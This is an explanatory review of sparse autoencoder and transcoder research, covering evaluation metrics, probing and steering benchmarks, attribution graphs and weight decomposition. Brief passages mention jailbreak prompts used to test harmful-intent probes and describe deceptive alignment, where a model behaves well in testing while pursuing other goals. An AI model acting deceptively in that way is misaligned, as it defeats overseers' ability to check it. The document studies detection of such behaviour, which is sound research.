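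These results weaken the case for Matryoshka SAEs a little, since SCR and TPP were among the tests on which they did best. The evidence from probing, SynthSAEBench and absorption remains, although Chanin didn't audit the absorption metric. His verdicts also depend on the synthetic data. When he changed how often features occur or how much their strengths vary, the correlation between SCR and MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. This is a reason to distrust SCR, but it also means that sparse probing might do worse on real features than on synthetic ones.

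Scores are more useful for comparing dictionaries than for validating any one of them. High explained variance shows that the latents retain most of the information in the activations. High probing accuracy shows that a few latents are enough to read off a particular concept. If a trained SAE beats versions of itself with parts frozen at random values by more than the noise, training has taught it something that the random parts can't supply. Korznikov and colleagues recommend making this comparison for every new design, separately for each metric. None of these results shows that the latents are the units the network uses, because a dictionary with absorbed or merged latents could achieve them too.

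### Is the description right?

People who use a latent usually rely on its description, which is a hypothesis about when the latent is active and what it does. The easiest way to form one is to look at the inputs that activate the latent most strongly, but these can be misleading. The latent's weaker activations may have a different meaning, which would make the description too narrow. The top examples also don't show which inputs fit the description but fail to activate the latent, as "short" did with the S-word latent.

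Looking at examples that activate a latent at different strengths helps with the first problem. Korznikov and colleagues did this for SAEs on the image model CLIP, showing pictures from the top of each latent's activation range and from lower down. They compared trained SAEs with ones whose weights were entirely random. Some trained latents in layers 3 and 9 had a clearer theme, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous, and the difference from the random SAEs wasn't always sharp.

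A stricter test is to predict new activations from the description alone. Korznikov and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini describe 200 latents from each SAE, using up to 15 top examples per latent. For each latent, another copy of the model then read 100 passages, half of which activated the latent, and predicted which ones did. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. A possible explanation is that similar texts tend to have similar activations, so the texts furthest along a random direction may well share a theme.

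The even split between active and inactive passages also makes the description look more reliable than it would be in practice. Suppose it is right about 90% of both kinds, for a score of 0.90, but the latent is active on only 1% of ordinary passages. Out of 1,000 ordinary passages, the description would correctly pick out 9 of the 10 active ones, but it would also pick out 99 inactive ones. Only one in twelve of its positive predictions would be right, so someone who used it to monitor a model would get mostly false alarms.

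The inactive passages are too easy as well, because researchers choose them at random. If a latent responds only to labradors, the description "dogs" will still score well, since few random passages mention dogs of any kind. A better test would include near misses, such as passages about poodles. To detect absorption, it would include many words that fit the description and check whether the latent fails to activate on any of them. The first-letter test does this for spelling, but for a concept such as deception, someone would first have to label the examples reliably.

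Even a perfect prediction of when a latent is active doesn't establish what the latent does. When the decoder is shuffled, every latent keeps its description but pushes the network in an unrelated direction. Establishing what a latent does takes a causal test of an effect predicted in advance from the description, like Cunningham and colleagues' removal of the apostrophe latent. RAVEL is a weaker check on descriptions because it learns which combination of latents to replace. A high score shows that the combination controls the answer, but not that any single latent has the meaning someone gave it.

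### Networks with known answers

Synthetic activations have known features, but no network computes with them. For a more realistic test, researchers have studied networks trained on board games, where the position of the pieces provides a list of facts that the network should represent. In chess, an SAE with no latent for "a knight on f3" would look incomplete. But the network may organise these facts differently from the list. In Othello, a researcher who scored dictionaries on whether they found black and white stones could reject one that had correctly found "my stone" and "your stone".

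Researchers already know roughly which information a network's circuit uses to complete a sentence with the right name, so they can build a dictionary from labelled examples and test whether an SAE controls the network's answer as well as that dictionary does. This tests the latents' effects inside a real language model, but only for one narrow task, and the labelled dictionary could be wrong. InterpBench removes the doubt about the mechanism because researchers trained its transformers to contain known circuits. But it is designed for methods that search for circuits, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that it isn't directly applicable to SAEs.

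They suggest using synthetic data to test both SAEs and the hypotheses behind them. Researchers could generate activations from single directions, curved features or other structures, train the same SAEs on each, and see which data produce the behaviour they observe on language models. SynthSAEBench already reproduces several patterns with single directions, including the trade-off between precision and recall as L0 changes. Someone would still need to show that curved features don't reproduce those patterns equally well.

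## Do dictionaries beat simpler tools?

Researchers can also judge a dictionary by what it helps them do, which doesn't require a list of the true features. If its latents are the units that a network uses, they should help people detect what the network represents and predict or change its behaviour. They should do so at least as well as simpler methods, since a dictionary takes millions or billions of activations to train, while a simple classifier may need only a hundred examples.

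A result where the dictionary beats a linear probe is easier to interpret than one where it loses. Someone with plenty of good labelled examples of a concept can fit a probe to exactly that concept. An SAE learns without labels and discards part of the activation, so it starts at a disadvantage. It is more likely to win when labels are scarce or misleading, or when nobody knows which concept to label.

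### Probing with poor data

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with five ordinary methods on a collection of 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a text. For each text, they took one activation from Gemma 2 9B, at the last token. The SAE probes worked like the sparse probing in SAEBench, with 16 or 128 latents. The ordinary methods, which ranged from logistic regression to small neural networks, used the activation directly.

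They expected SAE probes to help most with poor data, because a probe on 16 latents has only 16 weights to fit. Logistic regression on this model's activations has 3,584, one per dimension, and can easily pick up chance patterns in a small sample.

The researchers imagined a practitioner who tries every method on validation data and uses the best one on new data. They measured whether adding SAE probes to the practitioner's options raised the score on the new data. Adding them can also lower the score, if an SAE probe does well in validation by luck. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. The researchers then cut the training set to as few as two examples, or made one class as rare as 5%. The practitioner chose SAE probes on up to 40 tasks, but the average still didn't improve. When the researchers flipped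 some training labels at random, a single SAE probe did worse on average than logistic regression.

SAE probes also tended to transfer worse to unfamiliar inputs. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. AUC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. On French translations, the latent's AUC fell to 0.64 because it didn't respond to the French phrase.

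Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes on one dataset, using each latent's highest activity anywhere in the text instead of its activity at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then let the ordinary probes combine information across tokens too, with learned weights, and the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%. In a blog post about the project, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that SAE results repeatedly looked promising until they tried hard to find a strong alternative.

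### Steering a model towards a concept

Steering means changing a model's activations during text generation to change its output. With an SAE, researchers usually add a latent's decoder direction to the activation or fix the latent at a high value. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested SAEs on steering and detection, using two Gemma 2 models and 500 concepts for each of four layers. The concepts came from published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so in principle each had a matching latent.

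GPT-4o-mini wrote training texts for the supervised methods, which got 144 examples per concept. At the prices Wu and colleagues give, the examples for one concept cost less than a cent. To test steering, they had the model answer ordinary instructions while each method steered it towards a concept. A language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them gets 0 overall.

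| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of finetuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen using the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear artificial tomography (LAT) | 0.712 | 0.127 |
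| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not possible |

Difference in means is a very simple method. It takes the average activation on texts with a concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as a direction. It easily beat the SAE at detection, but it won on only 59% of concepts at steering, with ties counted as half a win.

Most of the SAE's failure at detection comes from the descriptions of its latents. When Wu and colleagues chose a latent using the labelled examples instead of the descriptions, the SAE's AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly found a latent that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, although its automatic description was about researchers and scientific authors. But 0.917 isn't impressive, because a classifier that only counted words got 0.914.

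The latents that were better at detecting concepts were no better at steering. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE, so weak steering isn't peculiar to dictionaries. A direction that reveals whether a concept is present doesn't necessarily produce that concept when added to the model's activations. Prompting is also a demanding baseline, because developers train these models to follow instructions.

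In May 2026, *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly reversed this finding. Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that SAEs had done badly because people were steering with mislabelled latents. They labelled latents using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag posts by topic. They measured how well each latent's activity predicted each tag, and kept the 50 best matches after filtering out rare tags and latents that seemed to have little effect on the model's output. On several forums, steering Gemma 2 9B with these latents scored close to the LoRA result from *AxBench*, though prompting was still better. The LoRA result was about 0.6 for this model, three to four times what Wu and colleagues had got from SAEs.

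LoRA was scored on Wu and colleagues' concepts and nobody trained it on the Stack Exchange tags, so the comparison with it isn't like for like. The tags may also be easier, since a tag like "baseball" is simpler to write about than many automatic descriptions, and prompting also scored higher on the tags. But Jørgensen and Hansen found that SAEs nearly matched prompting on the rating for including the concept, which depends most directly on the label. I think this is good evidence that bad labels caused part of the original failure. It is weaker evidence that SAEs are a good way to steer, since someone with labelled posts could also have used them to train a direction. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to the model and think it is mainly useful for checking whether a latent's label is right.

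### Google DeepMind looks for harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test in which they tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests to Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised with a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals). They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that weren't in the training data. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters.

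They predicted that a probe on a few latents would transfer better than an ordinary linear probe, which has more room to learn irrelevant details of the training prompts. But the linear probe was nearly perfect even on the new jailbreaks, while the best single latent couldn't fit even the training data well. Probes on about 20 latents fit the training data and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks.

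The SAEs had learned from ordinary text, so the team trained them further on conversations. This closed only about half the gap. They also fitted a linear probe to the SAE's reconstruction, so that the probe was not limited to a few latents. It still did significantly worse on the unfamiliar prompts than a probe fitted to the original activation, so the SAE must have discarded information the probe needed.

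The team announced that it would give fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. Smith and colleagues stress that this experiment alone wouldn't have been enough to justify the decision. They cite the results on probing and steering, another team's failure to remove dangerous knowledge with SAEs, and known faults such as absorption. They argue that if dictionaries were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where dictionaries beat simpler tools. They had seen a few successes, but mostly on narrow problems, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text). They expected transcoders and crosscoders to have the same problem.

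They kept SAEs as a tool for exploring puzzling behaviour and thought that work on specific faults was still worthwhile, with Matryoshka SAEs as an encouraging example. In December 2025, a post led by Neel Nanda, who heads the team, made a broader case for "pragmatic interpretability". It argued that reverse-engineering whole models had progressed too little and that researchers should aim at more immediate problems. Barez and colleagues treat this as one of six research orientations, alongside an "ambitious" one that still aims at complete understanding. A few years is arguably a short trial for so large a goal, though that is less reassuring to someone who expects to need the results soon.

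### When nobody knows what to look for

Linear probes, difference in means and LoRA all need someone to name the concept first. An auditor checking a model before release may not know what is wrong with it, and someone comparing two versions of a model may not know what changed. A dictionary gives them a list of candidates. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that a probe gives one direction per task, while a dictionary's latents can reveal several separate patterns. They also note that public tools for browsing latents already exist.

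Researchers have used dictionaries to find real problems this way, at least in datasets. While preparing their experiment, Smith and colleagues used SAEs to discover that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. A probe could have used these differences as a shortcut, so the team removed them. Removing them probably helped the linear probes, which makes the later comparison slightly unfair to the SAEs.

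Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar shortcut in the texts by people and ChatGPT. The latent that best separated the two responded mainly to punctuation, which worked because ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop and people's more often ended in a space. Another latent exposed errors in CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, by responding to ungrammatical sentences that included many labelled grammatical. The majority vote of three language models differed from the CoLA label for 25% of a sample of sentences.

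In both cases they later got the same result without an SAE. When they ran an ordinary probe for detecting ChatGPT's texts over millions of tokens of other text, it too responded most to punctuation. A logistic regression trained on CoLA also flagged many of the mislabelled sentences. Smith and colleagues likewise think they could have found their formatting problem by other means, given more time.

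These later successes are weaker evidence against dictionaries than the probing results. The researchers who tried the simpler methods already knew what they were looking for, and someone who didn't might not have thought to try them. On CoLA's mislabelled sentences, the single latent was right considerably more often than logistic regression, which had learned from the faulty labels. But the two were about equally accurate over all sentences, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones.

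The evidence from model audits is similar. Anthropic ran an auditing game, in which investigators look for a problem that researchers have deliberately trained into a model. SAEs seemed to have an edge at first, but Sam Marks, one of the researchers involved, reports that semantic search was a good alternative. Semantic search searches the model's training data by meaning, without examining the model's internals. It requires access to that data, which an outside auditor may not have.

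Marks thinks people overrate the search for completely unexpected problems, and puts only about 35% of interpretability's expected value there. He sees more value in cases where people know what they want to remove but have no data that isolate it. For example, a profession classifier may have partly learned gender, as in SAEBench's test with biographies. A person can read the descriptions of the latents the classifier uses and switch off those about gender, without any labelled examples of gender.

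Here too, the simple alternative of deleting gendered words from the text did well. Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought, but argues that harder versions have no such shortcut. For example, a model might say what it believes or what it thinks a person believes, and the two may match in all the available data. Someone replying in the same discussion doubts that this will come up much, because anyone prepared to invest heavily in interpretability could invest in collecting better data instead. That seems right for gender but less obviously right for honesty, where people would have to know the truth to label the data.

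### Wrong latents or the wrong concepts?

One explanation for the negative results is that SAEs merge, split or miss the network's own features. This is plausible because most SAE designs missed the large majority of the known features in a synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues.

Another possibility is that the latents are right but the researchers tested for the wrong concepts. The network might use a concept that usually coincides with "harmful intent" as people define it but differs in a few cases, which would then count as the latent's mistakes. Marks argues that even a perfect dictionary might not make sparse probes transfer better. In his view, the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they use only a few sensible concepts, which could be false however good the dictionary is.

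The two explanations make different predictions:

| Experiment | If the latents are wrong | If the concepts don't match |
|---|---|---|
| Probe the reconstruction instead of the activation | accuracy falls | accuracy stays about the same |
| Improve the dictionary | SAE probes catch up on human labels | SAE probes stay behind on human labels |
| Predict what the network itself will do | latents do badly | latents do well |

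The probe on the reconstruction supports the view that the dictionary is at fault, because a complete dictionary would preserve the information that the linear probe found, whatever concepts the network uses. The evidence on whether better dictionaries help is mixed. Further training on conversations helped Google DeepMind's SAEs. But when Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024, the newer ones were only slightly better at probing, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

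Predicting the network's own behaviour would be the most informative of the three experiments. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post suggested testing whether latents can predict, partway through a prompt, that the model is going to refuse. The harmful-intent experiment couldn't test this because its labels deliberately recorded only the user's intent, so a harmful prompt kept its label even when a jailbreak worked and the model complied.

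The "living room" latent shows how hard it can be to tell the explanations apart without such a test. The network may have a feature for the English phrase, which the latent represents correctly, or it may have one feature for living rooms in any language, which the latent covers only in part.

A member of the Google DeepMind team replied to Marks that the size of the gap matters under either explanation. He would have been content with SAE probes that came close to linear probes, but he took a large gap to mean that the SAE lacks the concept someone needs. This is a fair point about usefulness, though it doesn't settle whether the latents are the network's own units. Marks concludes from the same results that if a plain classifier can do a task, the task didn't require interpretability, and that this counts against the whole field, not only against dictionaries.

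### Should researchers stop looking for mechanisms?

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a guest commentary, rejects mechanistic interpretability altogether. It mainly argues that neural networks are complex systems like the weather, which nobody forecasts by tracking molecules. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out nearly everything, including the rare cases in which no simple rule works, which are often the dangerous ones.

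The commentary also describes problems with earlier interpretability work. One method for highlighting the parts of an image that mattered to a network produced almost the same highlights after researchers randomised some of the network's layers. A neuron in BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different dataset. Researchers spent months finding the components behind one task in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, and those components explained the task less well when its format changed slightly. The commentary instead recommends representation engineering, which studies and manipulates patterns across many neurons without first working out the mechanism behind them.

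The argument about length is strong against a complete explanation of a model, but many uses need much less. Smith and colleagues are pessimistic about SAEs, but they think an approximate account could be enough to debug a failure or detect deception. A dictionary also doesn't have to be short, because a person reads only the few latents active on one input. An SAE with a million latents on Gemma 2 9B has over 7 billion weights for a single layer, compared with about 9 billion in the whole model. A dictionary that large can in principle include rare cases, but it may miss them because SAEs learn common features best.

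Marks also expects that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, rough and partial interpretability should be useful already. On this view, the programme could be useful even if full understanding is impossible, but its practical record so far is stronger evidence against it.

Representation engineering doesn't clearly do better on the same tests. In *AxBench*, LAT, one of its original methods, detected concepts about as well as SAE latents chosen by description, and was slightly worse at steering. Difference in means, which also needs no account of the mechanism, did better than SAEs at both detection and steering. So the results favour simple supervised directions more than top-down methods in general.

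Barez and colleagues argue that safety training and tests that look only at behaviour are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing while pursuing other goals. This is a reason to keep studying networks' internals, but linear probes do that too. They also say it isn't clear whether current mechanistic methods are good enough for the failures that behavioural tests miss.

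## Do dictionaries explain computation or only activations?

Suppose someone had a perfect dictionary for the activations on either side of a layer. Latents for "blue" and "square" go in, a latent for "exactly one of the two" comes out, and none of them ever makes a mistake. At least two different layers would fit this description. If $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of the two inputs, the layer could compute either of these:

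$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$$

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$$

The two formulas agree when each of $a$ and $b$ is 0 or 1. If both inputs are 0.5, the first formula gives 0 and the second gives 1. The dictionary is equally correct for both layers, so someone who knew only the dictionary couldn't predict the network's output for this unusual input.

The two layers differ in their weights. Sharkey and colleagues note that identifying a mechanism from latents takes further analysis, which can be laborious, resource-intensive or dependent on the chosen data. Researchers have tried to address this by connecting latents into circuits, by decomposing the weights themselves, and by training networks whose weights are easier to interpret.

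### A stand-in for the network

Connecting SAE latents into circuits is difficult because thousands of neurons lie between a latent before an MLP sublayer and a latent after it, and how those neurons respond depends on the rest of the input. Researchers have built such circuits, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that the ones Marks and others interpreted had a faithfulness of only 0.21, on a scale where the whole network scores 1.

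Dunefsky and colleagues wanted connections between latents that hold for every input, and a transcoder provides them by replacing the neurons. If an early latent writes direction $d$ to the residual stream and a later latent reads with template $e$, their direct connection is the inner product $e \cdot d$. If that product is 0.5 and the early latent is active at strength 3, the later latent's score rises by 1.5.

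In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can write to the MLP outputs of their own layer and all later ones. They used up to 10 million latents for an 18-layer language model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Replacing all of a model's MLP sublayers with the latents gives what they call a replacement model. The replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts.

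That figure depends heavily on the prompts. Ameisen and colleagues kept only cases where the original network was right but less than 80% confident. On a narrow set of prompts, *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) found 98.7% agreement between the small model Qwen-3 0.6B and its replacement.

Because the stand-in disagrees with the network half the time, Ameisen and colleagues build a corrected copy of it for each prompt. They freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token takes from earlier ones, and the normalisation denominators at their values in the original network. They then add the transcoder's error at each layer and token as a constant. The copy now reproduces the original network exactly, but this match doesn't measure the quality of the latents, because random latents would match just as well with larger corrections.

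The corrected copy is simple enough to draw as an attribution graph, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the errors and the possible next tokens. Each edge is the direct effect of one node on another, and a latent's score before its threshold is the sum of its incoming edges. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the graph shows three main paths. Latents for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate latents for outputting D, A and G in the right positions, which promote "DAG".

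Full graphs can have millions of edges. Pruning typically removes nine in ten nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour, and people then group the remaining latents by hand. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have since replicated and extended the method.

### What the errors hide

Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of latents instead of errors. Completeness is the average share of a node's incoming influence that doesn't come from errors, weighted toward nodes that matter more to the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt instead of to an error. *Cross-Layer TopK* reports an average completeness of 0.902 and an average replacement score of 0.617 over 100 prompts for Qwen3-8B.

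Errors that accumulate along a path would explain the gap between these numbers. If each step in a chain of five gets 90% of its input from latents, only 59% of the influence traces back to the start. A graph can therefore look nearly complete at every node but leave more than a third of the output's causes unexplained.

An error node has no incoming edges, so tracing stops there. This is usually a nuisance, but sometimes it hides everything of interest. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, writing the request in scrambled capitals and misspellings, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so nobody could trace how the model had recognised the request. Safety researchers would most want explanations for strange inputs like this, but a transcoder trained on ordinary text is likely to do worst on them.

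Because attention is frozen, the graph also can't explain why the model attends to one token rather than another. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting part. When the model correctly answers "(B) 1945" to a question about the end of the Second World War, the graph leads back to the letter B without explaining how the model picked it.

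Attribution graphs also omit inactive latents, although a mechanism may work by keeping a latent off. In Haiku, latents for well-known people suppress latents for "can't answer". An explanation of why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan therefore has to include the inactive "can't answer" latents. Ameisen and colleagues found relevant inactive latents by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about the invented "Michael Batkin", but this method requires guessing which prompts to compare.

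### Right answer, wrong mechanism

Even a transcoder with no error might compute its output differently from the network. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by changing activations in the original network and in a copy that used transcoders with their errors corrected, then comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects in the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Larger dictionaries did not match the network any better, and may have matched it slightly worse.

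Experiments can still support specific claims from a graph. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because the word after it is "accountant". Latents for "accountant" were already active before the article. Setting such latents to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it much more likely in cases where the model had failed. The effect was weaker when all the other latents were frozen, so part of it passes through intermediate latents, as the graph indicates. This is good evidence for one short part of the mechanism, but not for the rest of the graph.

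Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how a transcoder can misrepresent the computation of a single layer. The layer computes the absolute value of each entry of its input separately, and a transcoder normally learns this correctly. Olah then repeated one input in the training data, with its first three entries equal to 1 and the rest 0. The correct mechanism needs three active latents for this input, but a single latent that detects the whole pattern can replace them. The transcoder learned that latent, memorising an example that the real layer processes like any other.

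Nudging an input exposes the mistake. In the real layer, raising the first entry changes only the first output, while the memorising latent raises all three. The Jacobian is the table of all such effects. Penalising differences between the Jacobians of the transcoder and the layer removed the memorising latent, although other latents remained slightly wrong. Olah calls the note very preliminary and doesn't think real transcoders should match the Jacobian perfectly. If a network spreads one feature over ten neurons that also represent other features, the Jacobian contains traces of those other features, which an explanation should leave out.

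*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) made the same comparison on real models, using six public transcoders for Gemma 3 models. In late layers, the transcoders matched the Jacobian less well than a sparse selection of the MLP's own neurons did, with cosine similarity 0.1 to 0.2 lower. Latents that corresponded to neurons accounted for almost all of the match the transcoders achieved.

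*ADAG* (2026) traces circuits through plain MLP neurons and groups the neurons afterwards, which avoids the risk that a mechanism is an artifact of the dictionary. But neurons are not clearly the better choice. In the tests by Ameisen and colleagues, both kinds of transcoder substantially beat neurons on interpretability and on how much of the graph they explained, though neither test shows whether the mechanism is right.

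### Are cross-layer transcoders rewarded for skipping steps?

Cross-layer transcoders have a further problem, because their latents can write to every later layer and so can bypass the computation there. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) demonstrates this with a hand-built network. The network has four on-off inputs in two pairs and outputs "true" if exactly one input in each pair is on. The first layer checks each pair, and a single neuron in the second layer combines the results.

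The cross-layer transcoder reconstructed both layers perfectly without using any latents in the second. Of its eight live latents in the first layer, four each activated on one of the four input patterns with the answer "true" and wrote that answer directly to the second layer's output. The other four activated when a pair failed. In effect, the transcoder had learned a lookup table. Removing the second layer's neuron from the real network destroys the answer, yet a graph based on this transcoder would show no computation in that layer. Ordinary transcoders trained on the same network, one per layer, found both steps.

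The usual sparsity penalty encourages the shortcut. It multiplies a latent's activation by the length of all its decoder directions joined into one vector (and then applies a function that levels off, which I ignore here). Two latents that each write a vector of length 1 to one layer have a total penalty of 2, while one latent that writes both vectors has a penalty of $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. With ten layers, the penalty is about 3.2 instead of 10. The same kind of reduction leads a dictionary to merge "dog" and "labrador", but here it merges steps of a computation. A TopK rule limits only the number of active latents, so under it a latent can write to extra layers with no added penalty.

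The same thing seems to happen in language models. Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small and found that layer 0 often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers. Ordinary transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers in every layer. On Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the cross-layer transcoder's contribution to the output came from layers 0 and 1.

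Lange and colleagues also compared how ordinary transcoders and a cross-layer transcoder explain Gemma 2 2B's recitation of the MIT software licence, which contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". The ordinary transcoders had latents for lists of present-tense verbs, which helped produce "sell". These latents also responded to 11 of 20 unrelated prompts with such lists and to none of 20 controls. Steering with them changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence. Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to these latents in the cross-layer transcoder, whose graph suggested pure memorisation. They accept that memorisation could be the correct explanation, since nobody knows how the model actually recites the licence. The two sets of transcoders also came from different developers, so some differences may not be due to the cross-layer design.

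Active latents aren't always concentrated in the earliest layers. In Qwen3-8B, *Cross-Layer TopK* finds that their number peaks at layer 16, where reconstruction is hardest. It also reports 13.8 active latents at layer 3 but only 0.9 at the last of the 36 layers, and links this difference to early latents being able to help reconstruct more layers. A bias towards early latents seems likely, but how much computation it hides probably varies between models.

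Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed the trade-off in 2025. In one ordinary transcoder graph, seven latents for Copenhagen activated one another in sequence. The cross-layer version collapsed them into latents in layer 1, which made the graph easier to read but hid a loop in which latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other. Collapsing the chain is misleading unless each step only repeats the one before it.

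A commenter on the work by Lange and colleagues argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the toy network on values between on and off. The two layers at the start of this section show why this test is sensible. Lange and colleagues liked the idea but think faithfulness requires more, because two methods of multiplication can give the same answer for every pair of numbers and still be different methods.

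The fix they consider most promising is to penalise the decoder direction for each layer separately, so that writing to ten layers incurs ten times the penalty of writing to one. They hadn't tried it, but a commenter who had tried it on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active latents were spread across layers and found training harder to tune. Another proposal is to let latents write only to, say, the next five layers. That would reduce the compute needed for training and rule out the longest shortcuts, but a latent could still skip steps within that range.

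### Proofs from crosscoders

Crosscoders share latents across layers but don't show how one layer produces the next. *Interactions between crosscoder features* measures how much of the computation this leaves unexplained by trying to use a crosscoder in a compact proof of a network's performance. Running the network on every example in a dataset always proves how well it performs on that dataset. A compact proof uses knowledge of how the network works to bound that performance with less computation, so the proof's length and the bound's tightness together measure understanding.

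The proof follows the crosscoder's error from layer to layer. If a layer can stretch differences by at most a factor $K$, the error bound grows as

$$\varepsilon_l \le K\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + t_l$$

where $t_l$ is the error from predicting the layer's output using the latents. With $K = 2$ and $t_l = 0.1$ in every layer, starting from no error, the bound is 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.5 after four layers. It soon becomes too loose to say anything. The paper gets meaningful bounds for single MLP sublayers, but none for a whole model.

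Part of $t_l$ comes from interactions between latents. The proof is short if each latent's effect can be computed separately and added to the others, but this doesn't work for a neuron that receives several latents at once. The paper therefore finds the latent with the largest effect on each neuron and counts the input from the others as interaction, weighted by how strongly the neuron influences the output. In ordinary crosscoders, the largest latent supplies only about 30% of a neuron's input. Penalizing input from the other latents during training raised this share to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction, and to 80% with reconstruction error about 20% higher.

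Fewer interactions make a network easier to explain one latent at a time, but much of the computation happens in those interactions. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are 1 when "blue" and "square" are present, respectively, and 0 otherwise. A neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ then outputs 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. A crosscoder could eliminate this interaction by learning a single latent for "blue square", but the explanation would then omit the step that combined the concepts.

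### Splitting the weights

Some researchers have stopped decomposing activations and divide the weights instead. In January 2025, Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq, Lee Sharkey and others proposed attribution-based parameter decomposition. It writes the full list of a network's weights $\theta$ as a sum of components of the same size:

$$\theta = \theta_1 + \theta_2 + \dots + \theta_C$$

The components are trained so that they add up to the original weights, few are needed for any one input, and each is simple, which in practice means its matrices have low rank. The method chooses components for an input by using gradients to estimate how much each one affects the output, then checks that the most important ones reproduce the output without the others.

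In the triangle example, the weight matrix has columns $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, and a good decomposition splits it into three matrices that each keep one column and set the others to zero. If only feature 1 is active, the first matrix alone gives the same reading as the whole network. The method found this kind of solution in the toy model with five features in two dimensions. It also separated the mechanisms of small networks that compute a function of many inputs with fewer neurons than inputs. But each component is as large as the network, so the method quickly runs out of memory. It is also very sensitive to its settings, and gradients can give a wrong estimate of the effect of removing a component.

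Stochastic parameter decomposition, which Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey introduced in June 2025, uses much smaller pieces. It divides each weight matrix into pieces of rank one, each of which reads one direction and writes another:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{T}$$

Small auxiliary networks estimate, as a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1, how necessary each piece is for a given input. Training then multiplies each piece by a random number between $g_c$ and 1 and requires the network's output to stay the same, while a penalty keeps $g_c$ low. A piece with $g_c = 0$ must therefore be removable wholly or partly, in any combination with others. This catches pieces that seem unnecessary only because they cancel each other out, since removing one of them alone would change the output.

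The newer method recovered the known mechanisms more accurately and handled somewhat larger toy models, including one with 40 features in 10 dimensions. In November 2025, Casper Christensen and Logan Riggs adapted it to transformers. They recovered the expected two-step circuit in a toy model with induction heads, and found pieces of GPT-2 small connected with concepts such as golf and basketball. These pieces fall well short of explaining GPT-2 small, which is itself far smaller than the models to which researchers have applied dictionaries.

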